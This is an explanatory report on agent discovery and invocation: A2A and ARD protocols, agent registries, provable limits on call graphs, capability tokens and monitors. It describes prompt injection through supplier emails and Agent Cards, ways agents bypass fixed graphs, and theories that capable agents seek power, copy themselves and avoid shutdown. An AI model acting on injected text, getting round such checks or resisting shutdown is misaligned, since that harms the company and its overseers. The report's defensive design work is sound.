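# Should AI Agents Be Able to Discover and Invoke Other Agents at All?

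## How agents find and call one another

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools or calling other software. The model plans a step, acts, reads the result and plans again until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Some of the software it calls may itself be an agent, and a company can have several agents share one job. The company then has to decide which agents may call which others, and whether they may find and give work to agents that nobody at the company has heard of. It can restrict them to a fixed list of approved agents, let them search freely, or allow search within limits.

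Take a company that buys machine parts and has automated most of its purchasing with five agents. A, the purchasing assistant, takes requests from staff. M reads the mail that suppliers send, C searches their catalogues, O drafts orders and P makes payments. A is the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and hands parts of it to other agents. The company permits four calls: A may call M, C and O, and O may call P. A map of such permissions, with agents as points and permitted calls as arrows, is a call graph:

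A → M
A → C
A → O
O → P

The missing arrows matter too. A has no arrow to P, so it can get a supplier paid only through O. M, which reads whatever outsiders send, cannot call any other agent.

C finds the right part at a supplier abroad. Someone must classify the part for customs and work out the duty, but none of the five agents can do either, so the company needs a customs specialist. What A may do next depends on what the company has permitted, and "A may use other agents" is too coarse a description of that permission.

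### Five permissions

At least five permissions hide in that phrase, and a company can largely grant or refuse them separately.

- Seeing: A may find out that a customs agent exists, what it offers and how to reach it. This is discovery.
- Choosing: A may decide which of several customs agents gets the work.
- Calling: A may send the chosen agent a task to carry out. This is invocation.
- Passing authority: A may let permissions travel with the task, for instance a login to the company's account with its customs broker. This is delegated authority.
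- Creating: A may start a new agent, say a second copy of its own model with instructions to act as a customs specialist. An agent that another agent starts for part of its own task is a subagent.

Discovery and invocation can each happen without the other. The company could let A search a public directory and draw up a shortlist of customs agents, but still require a purchasing manager to approve the call. A also calls O every day without discovering it, using an address that a developer typed into a configuration file. Standards engineers also separate the two. In October 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, approved a charter for a working group on agent discovery. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) limits the group to the step in which a client learns what an agent offers and how to reach it. It excludes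 ranking candidates, selecting one and communicating with it.

The possible damage depends largely on how much authority an agent gives the agent it calls. Suppose a company's agent, A, sends an unfamiliar agent the description of a hydraulic valve and asks for its tariff code. If the other agent is fraudulent, the company gets a wrong code and reveals that it is buying a valve. If A also shared the login for the company's customs broker, the fraudulent agent can file declarations in the company's name.

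The creation of new agents is easy to overlook because it involves no outside agent. A company could block every outside agent, and its system could still grow as its agents create subagents. Each new agent adds a node to the call graph, so the graph is fixed only if the company also denies agents permission to create others. "Recruitment" here means that an agent enlists another for its task, whether it found that agent or created it.

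### Four designs, in order of freedom

In a fixed call graph, people approve every arrow in advance, and the agents cannot add any while running. When the foreign order comes up, A reports that it cannot finish. A person then either finds a customs agent, checks it and adds an arrow, or does the paperwork by hand. Operators of ordinary software have long run their systems this way, often with a service mesh, infrastructure that identifies services to one another and enforces rules about which may call which.

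A reviewed registry is slightly less restrictive. It is a searchable directory of agents in which someone on the company's side has vetted each entry. A can search the registry while it works and call any agent it finds there without asking. It can therefore call a customs agent for the foreign order if the reviewers have admitted one, even if they didn't foresee the order.

In team-limited discovery, agent A can search among the agents run by a defined team, which could be the logistics department, the whole company or a group of firms with a contract between them. The agents are not reviewed individually. If logistics put a customs agent into service this morning, A can call it this afternoon, even though nobody has checked whether it suits purchasing. This design therefore ranks as freer than the reviewed registry, although a registry with thousands of entries offers far more candidates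 than a team of six. Both are forms of scoped discovery, in which agents search at run time but only within limits set by people.

Open discovery removes the boundary, so A searches among agents that nobody on the company's side has reviewed. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent found this way may refer the searcher to other agents, so the set of agents within reach can grow during the task.

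Their survey, written for the IETF, divides the field more finely, by who controls the set of agents that a searcher can find. A vendor may ship an application with its own subagents, a local administrator may control the set, several organisations may share their listings under a trust agreement, or anyone may offer an agent. The survey's remaining case, the known partner, fits the four designs least well. For example, a travel company may know a hotel chain and its domain name but have never seen the chain's booking agent. People have chosen the organisation without reviewing its agent, so the arrangement is closest to team-limited discovery, if "team" is defined loosely enough to include a partner organisation.

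Most deployments so far are fairly restricted. Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, describe them as largely closed, with agents finding one another by name inside a single vendor's platform and having no built-in way to reach agents on another. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, make the same distinction based on control. They describe a closed system as one run by a single operator, while an open system joins agents from many developers and cannot assume trust between them. A company can also combine the designs, for example by keeping the connection to P fixed and giving A a registry for everything else.

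### From a task to a call under A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, and that more than 150 organisations support it. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to their tools.

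The sequence starts with a task. A's model determines that classifying the part is beyond M, C, O and P. If the company allows it, the model then selects a search for help as the next action.

A then needs the address of an Agent Card, the machine-readable description that an agent publishes about itself. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives three ways to get one. A developer may have configured the address, or the card itself, beforehand. A may query a registry. If A knows the agent's domain, it may also request a file named agent-card.json from a fixed location there. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends the fixed location for public agents, but this works only if the caller already knows the domain name.

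A fetches the card with an ordinary web request. The card must give the agent's name and version, a description, the addresses where it accepts work, the technical features it supports, the kinds of input and output it handles, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and some keywords, and may have sample requests. The specification's sample card, for a route planner, advertises a "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer", with a sentence about road closures and a sample request for a drive to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. A customs card would presumably offer tariff classification, with a short promotional description. Ghumare likens the sample requests to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

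So A's model reads these lines. Language models are known to sometimes mistake material they are reading for instructions, because they receive both as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an agent will read so that the agent takes it as an instruction. For example, a supplier could end a routine email to M with a line telling the assistant to report that all competing offers have expired. M might obey, and A would then receive the claim from an agent it has good reason to trust. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that injected text can lead a model to leak data or use tools without permission. They argue that instructions in a prompt cannot be a sufficient defence, and that systems need checks outside the model.

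An Agent Card is the same sort of text, written by a stranger who wants the work. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare tells developers to treat every card as untrusted input, and he mentions that security researchers have described attacks carried in cards.

A then has to choose which agent to call. A2A gives skills no formal meaning, so A's software cannot compute whether a card matches a request. Either a model judges the fit, as Ghumare points out, or the developer has written a routing table. In the customs case, A's model would compare a few agents' self-descriptions and pick one. The standard card has no field for an agent's past performance, and if it did, the agent's publisher would fill it in.

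To call the customs agent, A's software takes the first address on the card that it can use, separately obtains any credentials the agent requires, and sends a message containing the task. The customs agent may answer at once. For longer work, it opens a task with an identifier, and A tracks the task through states such as working, input required, completed or failed until a result comes back.

A2A treats the called agent as opaque. Agent A sees its card, its messages, the task's progress and the result, but not the tools, memory or plans behind them. A therefore cannot tell from what it sees whether the customs agent did the work itself or called a subcontractor, so the company's call graph may be missing later calls.

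An agent can receive authority with the call or later. If the customs agent discovers halfway through that it needs a login or a person's approval, it moves the task into a state that means "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. A may supply it, refuse, or dispute the request. If A is itself working for another agent, it may pass the request up, so a request can go through several agents before it reaches a human. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that asked for it, over a separate secure channel, because a credential relayed along the chain passes through every agent in it.

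### What the protocol leaves open or optional

A2A standardises what a card looks like and where on a domain it sits, but not how a caller learns which domains to try. There is no official registry and no common way to query one, so a company with many agents has to build or buy its own index. Jimenez and colleagues found no shared standard across the field. Several projects let an agent search by ability ("find me something that classifies goods for customs"), but each describes agents in its own format.

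An agent can publish a card that requires no credentials from callers, because the part of the card that declares authentication requirements is optional. If the card does declare requirements, the server must check each request against them. Production systems must encrypt the connection, and callers should check the server's certificate to confirm that they have reached the domain they meant to reach. Jimenez and colleagues point out that this check does not establish trust in the agent behind the domain.

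Signing and verifying cards are both optional. A publisher may sign its card, which lets a caller verify that the card has not changed since the key holder signed it. Callers "should" verify at least one signature before they trust a card, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation, not a requirement. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers must turn on signing and verifying separately. Without these protections, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, anyone able to alter or swap the card can redirect the caller's requests to another machine or remove a login requirement.

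A dishonest organisation can also put a valid signature on an agent's card, so the caller still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work. A2A has no procedure for making that decision.

The technical part of reaching an unknown agent is fairly easy compared with deciding which agents to trust. Seethiraju and colleagues at the domain-name company Verisign say a caller needs to know where the agent is, what it does and which protocol it uses, and needs proof that both the description and the connection are genuine. They estimate that this information takes 1,026 bytes. That fits into one reply from the Domain Name System, the Internet's address book, since operators recommend keeping such replies to 1,232 bytes or less. The estimate rests on data about web services and tool servers, because data on live agents were scarce, but even a sizeable error would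 only require a second lookup.

Much of that burden falls on registries, which differ widely in what they check. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares several. The A2A Registry, a community directory, is more permissive than any of them.

| Registry | How an entry gets in | What a listing establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Registry | Anyone submits the address of a valid Agent Card | The card exists and has the right form |
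| MCP Registry (tool servers, not agents) | The publisher logs in through GitHub and, for names tied to a domain, proves control of the domain | Who published the entry; the registry does not inspect the code |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | The publisher signs a record, which servers at many organisations can store | The record comes unaltered from whoever signed it |
| NANDA Index | The publisher attaches credentials that a caller can verify cryptographically | An issuer vouches for particular claims about the agent |
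| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A company manages agents in its own directory, under its own access policies | The company administers the agent's identity and access |

Only the company directory comes close to a reviewed registry, because the caller's own organisation checks agents after they are published and before they are used. The others establish facts about a publisher or a file. Those facts are useful, but a customs agent with a fully documented publisher can still misclassify valves. A directory's label is not much help in telling whether its agents have been reviewed. Jimenez and colleagues describe the A2A Registry as curated, while its maintainers state their principle as "We trust the agent card". A company can turn an open directory into a reviewed one by running a private mirror and deciding what to copy into it. Singh and colleagues note that client applications can read the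 MCP Registry through private mirrors and curated feeds.

### Agentic Resource Discovery

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is the most ambitious attempt to give agents a way to find one another. heise online's *Agentic Resource Discovery* reports that Google introduced ARD with partners including Cisco, GitHub, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia and Snowflake. Version 0.91, dated 26 August 2026, is still a proposal.

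Under ARD, a publisher places a catalogue file on its own domain that lists the agents, tools and other services it offers. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, describes each entry as an identifier, a display name and a type, plus the details or a pointer to them. Search services index these files much as web search engines index pages. A would send such a service a query about customs classification and get back a list of candidates, with the provider of each and how to reach it. ARD then "steps out of the way", as Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* puts it, and A calls the agent it has picked through that agent's own protocol, which could be A2A.

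Bu, Guha and Smith (2026), in *ARD Specification*, base their case for the design on scale. Today a user or developer has to install each agent, or write it into the program, before anyone can use it. They expect thousands or millions of agents, which would be too many to install by hand. There would also be too many for the usual way of letting a model choose, which is to put every description into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. They would move the search to a separate service, which can weigh evidence such as who the publisher is and how others have used the agent without taking up room in the context window. The model would read only the results. At present, according to Microsoft's *Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, a newly installed coding assistant comes with a small set of tools, and an expert who connects more by hand ends up with dozens.

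This is a strong argument for search, since nobody will install a million agents by hand and no model should have to read a million descriptions. But a given company needs far fewer agents than that. The purchasing department needs one customs specialist, and a person can review one candidate, or five. The argument is stronger for a business that needs a different specialist every day, because reviewing each one before the first call would delay the work.

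The argument also doesn't extend to invocation. Bu, Guha and Smith write of models that "discover and invoke agents dynamically", but the mechanism they specify covers only discovery. An introduction to the proposal, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, lets each system's designer decide what to search, when to search and what to do with the results. A company could run an ARD search over a registry of agents that its own staff have vetted, or let A search the whole web and have a manager approve the first call to any new agent. Google's commercial registry already takes a more cautious approach, with company policies on outgoing connections and the option to pin a tool to a particular version. The IETF's working group has excluded indexing and search across the wider Internet from its initial phase, along with any method for evaluating trust.

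## What can be proved about a fixed call graph

A fixed call graph lets a company work out, before anything runs, which agents can set which others to work. The purchasing company has five agents, so 20 calls from one agent to another are possible, but the company permits only four. A can call M, C and O directly, and O can call P, so A can reach all four of the other agents. O can reach only P, and M, C and P can reach nobody because they aren't permitted to call any agent. A chain of one or more calls therefore links only five of the 20 ordered pairs of agents.

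The same search shows that every chain of calls ending at P passes through O, since nothing reaches P without O. The company can therefore put a spending check in O and know that no chain of calls bypasses it. If the company permitted all 20 calls, every agent could call every other, and M, which reads mail from strangers, could call P directly.

Now suppose A may also call an outside customs agent, X, which can call others.

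| Agent | Reach with the four permitted calls | Reach with all 20 calls | Reach with the four calls plus A → X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M, C, O, P | M, C, O, P | M, C, O, P, X and whatever X can reach |
| M | nobody | A, C, O, P | nobody |
| C | nobody | A, M, O, P | nobody |
| O | P | A, M, C, P | P |
| P | nobody | A, M, C, O | nobody |
| X | not in the graph | not in the graph | unknown |

The company cannot fill in the last row, so it cannot finish the first. It still controls which arrows end at its own agents. If P accepts calls only from O, a kind of rule that service meshes routinely enforce, then every chain to P still runs through O, however many agents X can call. But the company no longer has a complete list of who may end up handling the task.

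### When permissions can change

All this assumes that the arrows don't change. Computer scientists studied the harder case, in which they do, for operating systems in the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system by a table called the access matrix. It has a row for every subject, meaning anything that can act, and a column for every object, meaning anything a subject can act on, including other subjects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A set of commands changes the table. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it, and others might create or destroy subjects and objects.

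A starting table is "safe" for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. In the purchasing company's table, the rows and columns are both agents, and the right is "may call". The company wants to know whether M could ever acquire the right to call P.

The problem is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system. The proof builds a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's memory tape, and the rights in the table record the symbols on the tape and the machine's state. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system could therefore also decide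 whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Without commands that create subjects or objects, the imitation tape cannot grow, so the table has finitely many possible states and a program can in principle try them all. With one kind of right, a table for five agents has 20 cells and 2²⁰ possible states, about a million. A table for fifty agents has 2,450 cells, and the number of possible states has 738 digits. Harrison and colleagues prove that this version is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that every method takes exponential time in the worst cases.

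A fixed call graph is much simpler. Its agents have no commands for changing the table, so the right to call P stays where people put it, and following the arrows is enough to tell which agents can reach P. The slow case corresponds to a team with fixed membership whose agents can pass rights to one another under conditional rules. The undecidable case corresponds to a platform where agents can also start subagents or admit agents they have found, and where the rules for passing on rights can take any form.

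A system of agents that grows can sometimes be analysed. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems, but Harrison and colleagues stress that a designer may still prove a particular system safe, and they advise looking for restricted cases. Even when the question is decidable, the answer may be that M can get the right to call P. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about systems whose commands each perform a single operation, but the main result still stands. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) emphasises that the difficulty varies sharply between natural wordings of the question.

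Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988) sets out the four rules of the take-grant model, a restricted protection model. If x has a "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has. If x has a "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has. Any subject can create a new node and hold any rights over it, and any subject can give up rights. Although the graph can grow without limit, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the starting graph, whether x could ever obtain a given right over y.

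This works because creating a node never produces a new right over something that already existed. The new node starts with no rights, so a right over P can only come from a subject that already holds one, and it can only spread along take and grant arrows. The algorithm searches for such a route. If the company lets A create any number of subagents but no take or grant arrow touches O, neither A nor any of its subagents can ever obtain O's right to call P.

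A single carelessly added arrow can change that answer. Bishop shows that when two subjects cooperate, a take or grant arrow between them lets rights pass in both directions. All the subjects joined by such arrows form an "island", in which each can obtain any right that another has. If A could grant rights to O, A could also obtain O's right to call P. Assuming that every subject cooperates is pessimistic, but it suits agents that an attacker may control.

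Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes systems that can grow, but in which a child never has more rights than its parent and no two types of subject can create each other, even indirectly. Safety is also decidable for these systems. This suggests that loose rules for spreading rights are the obstacle to proof, more than growth itself. A company that wants provable limits does not have to forbid its agents from creating others, provided that it can impose rules this strict and the software follows them.

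These theorems concern what agents may do and don't predict what they will do. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation among agents, argues that an agent with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict whether it will take a given sensitive action. Its conclusion that nobody can quantify the risk in advance goes too far, because the company can know that M has no arrow to P without predicting M's behaviour. A single agent inside a fixed graph is also just as hard to predict as one free to recruit others.

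Recent work on agents follows the 1976 advice to restrict the problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every set of safety rules, whether the set ever forbids anything. It then identifies a useful class of rules for which an algorithm can. *FAVA* (2026) represents an agent's data, operations and permissions as a finite graph and uses an automatic solver to search for forbidden routes by which labelled data could leave. Its guarantee holds if someone has validated the graph, so an unknown agent with unknown connections would have to stay outside the graph.

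### The confused deputy

A rule that P accepts calls only from O establishes who is calling, but not on whose behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this gap led Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, to lose its billing records. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

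The user didn't have permission to access that file, but the compiler did. The compiler, which Hardy calls a deputy serving two masters, had no way to indicate whether it was using the user's authority or its own for each job.

O is in the same position. When A asks O to order and pay for something, P sees only a permitted call from O. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the failure for agents as an agent using its own permission to do what the person who started the task asked, when that person is not allowed to access the resource involved. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does and runs the query.

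Language models make poor deputies because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The paper also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent to act for it.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one token for its statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not get the compiler to write there, because knowing the file's name would no longer be enough. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.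 They also gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free from confused-deputy attacks.

In the purchasing example, a manager might approve the purchase of a valve for €400. The company's software would issue a token valid for one payment of up to €400 to the valve's supplier. A passes the token to O, O passes it to P, and P checks the token as well as the caller. If planted text causes A to request a €4,000 payment to a different account, the token does not cover it. Likewise, A could give the customs agent a token for filing a single declaration instead of the login to the broker's account.

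For this to hold along a chain, each holder must be able to narrow a token and never widen it. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, define a grant by its purpose, the labels on the data it covers, the operations it allows, the destinations it allows and the number of further delegations. An agent may issue a new grant only if every part fits within its own and the remaining number of delegations falls. Write G₀ for the original grant and G₁, G₂, … Gₙ for those issued down the chain. Since

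Gₙ ⊆ Gₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀,

the last agent can have no authority that the original grant lacked. The argument does not depend on how many agents there are or on whether anybody has reviewed them. That makes it the best formal argument against insisting on a fixed graph: a company can limit what strangers do with its resources without knowing in advance who they are.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes working software at Amazon that applies this idea. The system lets agents start other agents and write new tools for themselves. A proof checker has verified, for the code that runs, that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, that the first agent's grant bounds every descendant's, and that no agent can grant authority to itself. Injected text can change what a model requests but not what it is permitted to do. The proofs have stated limits. For instance, a person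 can later widen a grant, and the build process, rather than a theorem, prevents agents from forging tokens.

Spending limits need extra care because they add up across agents. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two. In their model, every agent reserves its spending from a shared budget, and their proof requires each reservation to be a single indivisible step so that two agents cannot claim the same money.

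Most login systems do not yet let an agent narrow the access it passes on. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, explains that under OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, only the server that issues a token can reduce its scope. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, suggests building on them for chains of agents, so that a token might allow only reading one project folder. Niyikiza (2026) drafts a similar format for OAuth in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, but it is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard. A signed Agent Card does not solve this because, as Wei and Xiong note, it does not limit the authority a caller passes to the agent.

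Tran-Truong and colleagues compared shrinking grants with a static list of permitted destinations on constructed office workflows, such as summarising contracts and reviewing code. Against 26 attacks by an adversary who tried to stay within the rules, both let the same three leaks through. The grants also blocked ten other failures that the list allowed. In five of these, an agent carried on after someone had cancelled its task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

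The monitor's protection depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one convenient outside destination to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because the monitor correctly enforced a bad policy. The person who writes the grant therefore has much the same responsibility as the person who approves an arrow in the call graph.

### Text on permitted routes

A supplier, or someone posing as one, sends an email saying that its bank account has changed and that the open invoice is urgent. M reads the email and reports the new account to A. A puts it into an order for O, and O tells P to pay. M has called no other agent and every call was on the approved list, so the money goes to a thief even though the fixed graph worked as designed.

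The search at the start of this section missed this route because it followed only calls, but information also comes back in replies. Bishop gives separate rules for how information can move while every right stays fixed. Under these rules, information can cross each arrow in both directions if the caller can write to the agent it calls and read the reply. The company's four arrows connect all five agents, so information from any one of them can reach any other. The fixed graph cuts the possible calls from 20 to four and the pairs that a chain of calls can link from 20 to five, but all 20 information flows remain possible.

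That is a worst case, since Bishop counts every possible transfer as an actual one. Real agents summarise and leave things out, and A might well ignore a suspicious email, but a guarantee cannot depend on this behaviour. The company wants noninterference, which *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes as untrusted inputs being unable to influence trusted actions. To get it, the company has to restrict what agents can send along the arrows. P could accept a supplier number and an amount, with no free text, and look up the bank account in a record that M's messages cannot alter.

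Another approach is to track what agents have told one another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph of information transfers as a task runs. In its example, a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message, which adds one arrow to the graph. When the messaging agent contacts an agent that controls the phone's settings, the system adds a second arrow, recording how the request got there. The graph grows during the task even if the list of permitted calls stays the same.

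Confidential information can also leak through a fixed graph. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compares a two-agent layout with five fixed layouts of four to ten agents. The two-agent layout included no one who could wrongly receive a secret. Every larger layout created routes for disclosure, although leakage did not consistently rise with the number of agents.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit that applies to both call graphs and shrinking grants. A monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose and where the data is going, but not the content, cannot distinguish a harmless message from one containing a secret. If it permits the harmless message through some channel, it must also permit the secret one, and an outsider who can read the channel can then read the secret. All three leaks in their 26-attack test went through comments on code that outsiders could see. A monitor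 that searched the content stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents taking permitted actions may together reach a forbidden outcome that neither could reach alone, if the outcome needs something from each. For example, a fraudulent payment might need both a changed bank record and an approved invoice. The arrows in an ordinary call graph only join pairs of agents, so they cannot express this joint condition. Spera therefore uses a graph whose connections can require several things at once.

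As a remedy, *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes recording what happens in a session and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. The paper proves that no forbidden outcome occurs if the list of combinations is complete and the system checks actions one at a time. The first condition is hard to meet, and in one set of tests, data theft succeeded in none of 544 cases with the full list but in 39.9% after Muruaga removed a single pair. In a separate test, the checks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions outright.

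### Calls that are not on the map

If the company reviews the customs specialist X and adds it to the graph, X may still pass the work to subcontractors that A2A does not reveal. A contract can forbid subcontracting, but the company cannot confirm that X complies by searching its own graph. A narrow token that allows one declaration and names X as its only holder still helps, because a subcontractor cannot present it as its own and even a dishonest X can file only that declaration. The token does not protect the description of the valve, which X can forward to anyone.

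The company's own agents can bypass the graph too, if they have open access to the network. C searches suppliers' catalogues on the web. If its software can send any request to any address, C can reach an outside agent as easily as a catalogue page, even if the graph has no arrow to that agent. *ClawLess* (2026) concludes that a policy that cannot adapt to what an agent has already done can prevent leaks only by denying the agent either all sensitive files or all outgoing connections, even when the agent would never have opened a sensitive file.

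A fixed list in A's instructions or configuration therefore proves little by itself, because the reachability results hold only if something outside the models blocks every other route. Tran-Truong and colleagues set the same condition for their monitor. Tool calls, messages, writes to shared memory and the creation of new agents must all pass through it, and the network must refuse direct connections to arbitrary machines. For C, that means either a list of permitted catalogue sites or a gateway that fetches pages for C but cannot submit tasks to other agents.

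## Arguments on whether recruitment gives an AI system more power

How strict such barriers need to be depends partly on whether agents will tend to try to get past them. A long-standing argument in AI safety suggests they will. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, options or influence, so a capable agent has a reason to acquire them. Researchers call this behavior power-seeking. Recruitment looks like an obvious case, since an agent that enlists others gains the use of their abilities.

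### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. It also needs computing power, and it would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

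Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue an intermediate aim, such as filing a tax return, without one.

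The chess tutors are recruits, and the same reasoning applies to the purchasing company's agents. The customs specialist X would give A a skill. O already gives A access, since A can get a supplier paid only through O. Subagents provide computing time, because ten copies of A can search ten catalogues at once. They can also provide persistence, because a copy on another machine may keep working after A stops. Omohundro makes the point about persistence himself, writing that a system can protect itself against loss by copying itself, or by creating "proxy agents" that promote its goals, and spreading them over different places.

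He adds that such a system would still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. It should have more doubt about strangers it recruits than about copies of itself. Bostrom also says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. If A can call a customs expert, it has less reason to become one, so recruitment partly replaces other ways of growing more capable.

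### A definition of power, with a small example

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects on each visit. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the most reward, discounted this way, that an agent starting in state s can expect to collect.

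The power of a state is roughly its optimal value averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over the assumed distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total over time into an average per step, so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and control over other agents or people is not part of the definition.

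Suppose that A, stuck with its foreign order, can reach three outcomes: return the order to the purchasing manager, buy a domestic substitute, or leave the order open. Each is a state in which A then remains. Nothing is known about A's goal, so each outcome gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A will choose the best of the three and collect that reward at every later step, which makes its power equal to the average value of the best outcome. With n outcomes, the chance that every reward falls below x is xⁿ, so the average value of the best is

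1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = n/(n + 1).

With three outcomes, the average is 3/4. If recruiting X adds two more, such as importing the part at once or importing it into a bonded warehouse, the average rises to 5/6. Each further outcome adds less than the one before, because going from n to n + 1 outcomes raises the average by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

| Outcomes within reach | Average value of the best | Added by the last outcome |
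|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |

The averages depend on rewards being independent and of similar size. Under those assumptions, a reviewed registry with a handful of varied agents would give A nearly all the power that open discovery could. But if A's goal is to get this particular valve into the country, the fourth outcome may be the only one worth anything.

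The example also shows that the option to recruit can increase A's power on average even if A has little reason to use it. All five outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so recruiting X helps A in two cases out of five and makes no difference in the other three. If recruiting reduces A's reward by 0.1 on the same scale, it leaves A better off in only about 27% of cases. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because their measure of power is an average, which a few large gains can raise.

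### What the theorem requires

The main results concern what most goals favour. The theorem that compares recruiting with working alone requires that the futures open to A after recruiting contain a copy of the futures open to it after working alone, meaning an exact match once some pairs of states have swapped labels. It also requires that A can reach these futures only through one of those two actions. If both conditions hold and any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour recruiting as favour working alone.

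The proof pairs each shuffle that makes working alone strictly better with one that makes recruiting strictly better, produced by swapping the labels. No two shuffles share a partner. In the customs example, suppose a goal rewards only one of the five outcomes. Two of the outcomes can be reached only by recruiting, and the other three can be reached by either action. Recruiting is therefore strictly better for two of the five possible goals, and working alone is strictly better for none.

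Under a related theorem, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final states. An agent that has been shut down can reach only one final state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such reward-maximising agents tend to avoid shutdown.

Recruitment fits the first theorem if asking X for help leaves A able to do everything it could do before. The theorem may not apply if X sometimes refuses or ties up the budget, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet. They also limit the results to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. A language model in a purchasing department is not an optimal policy, and it cannot observe what X is doing.

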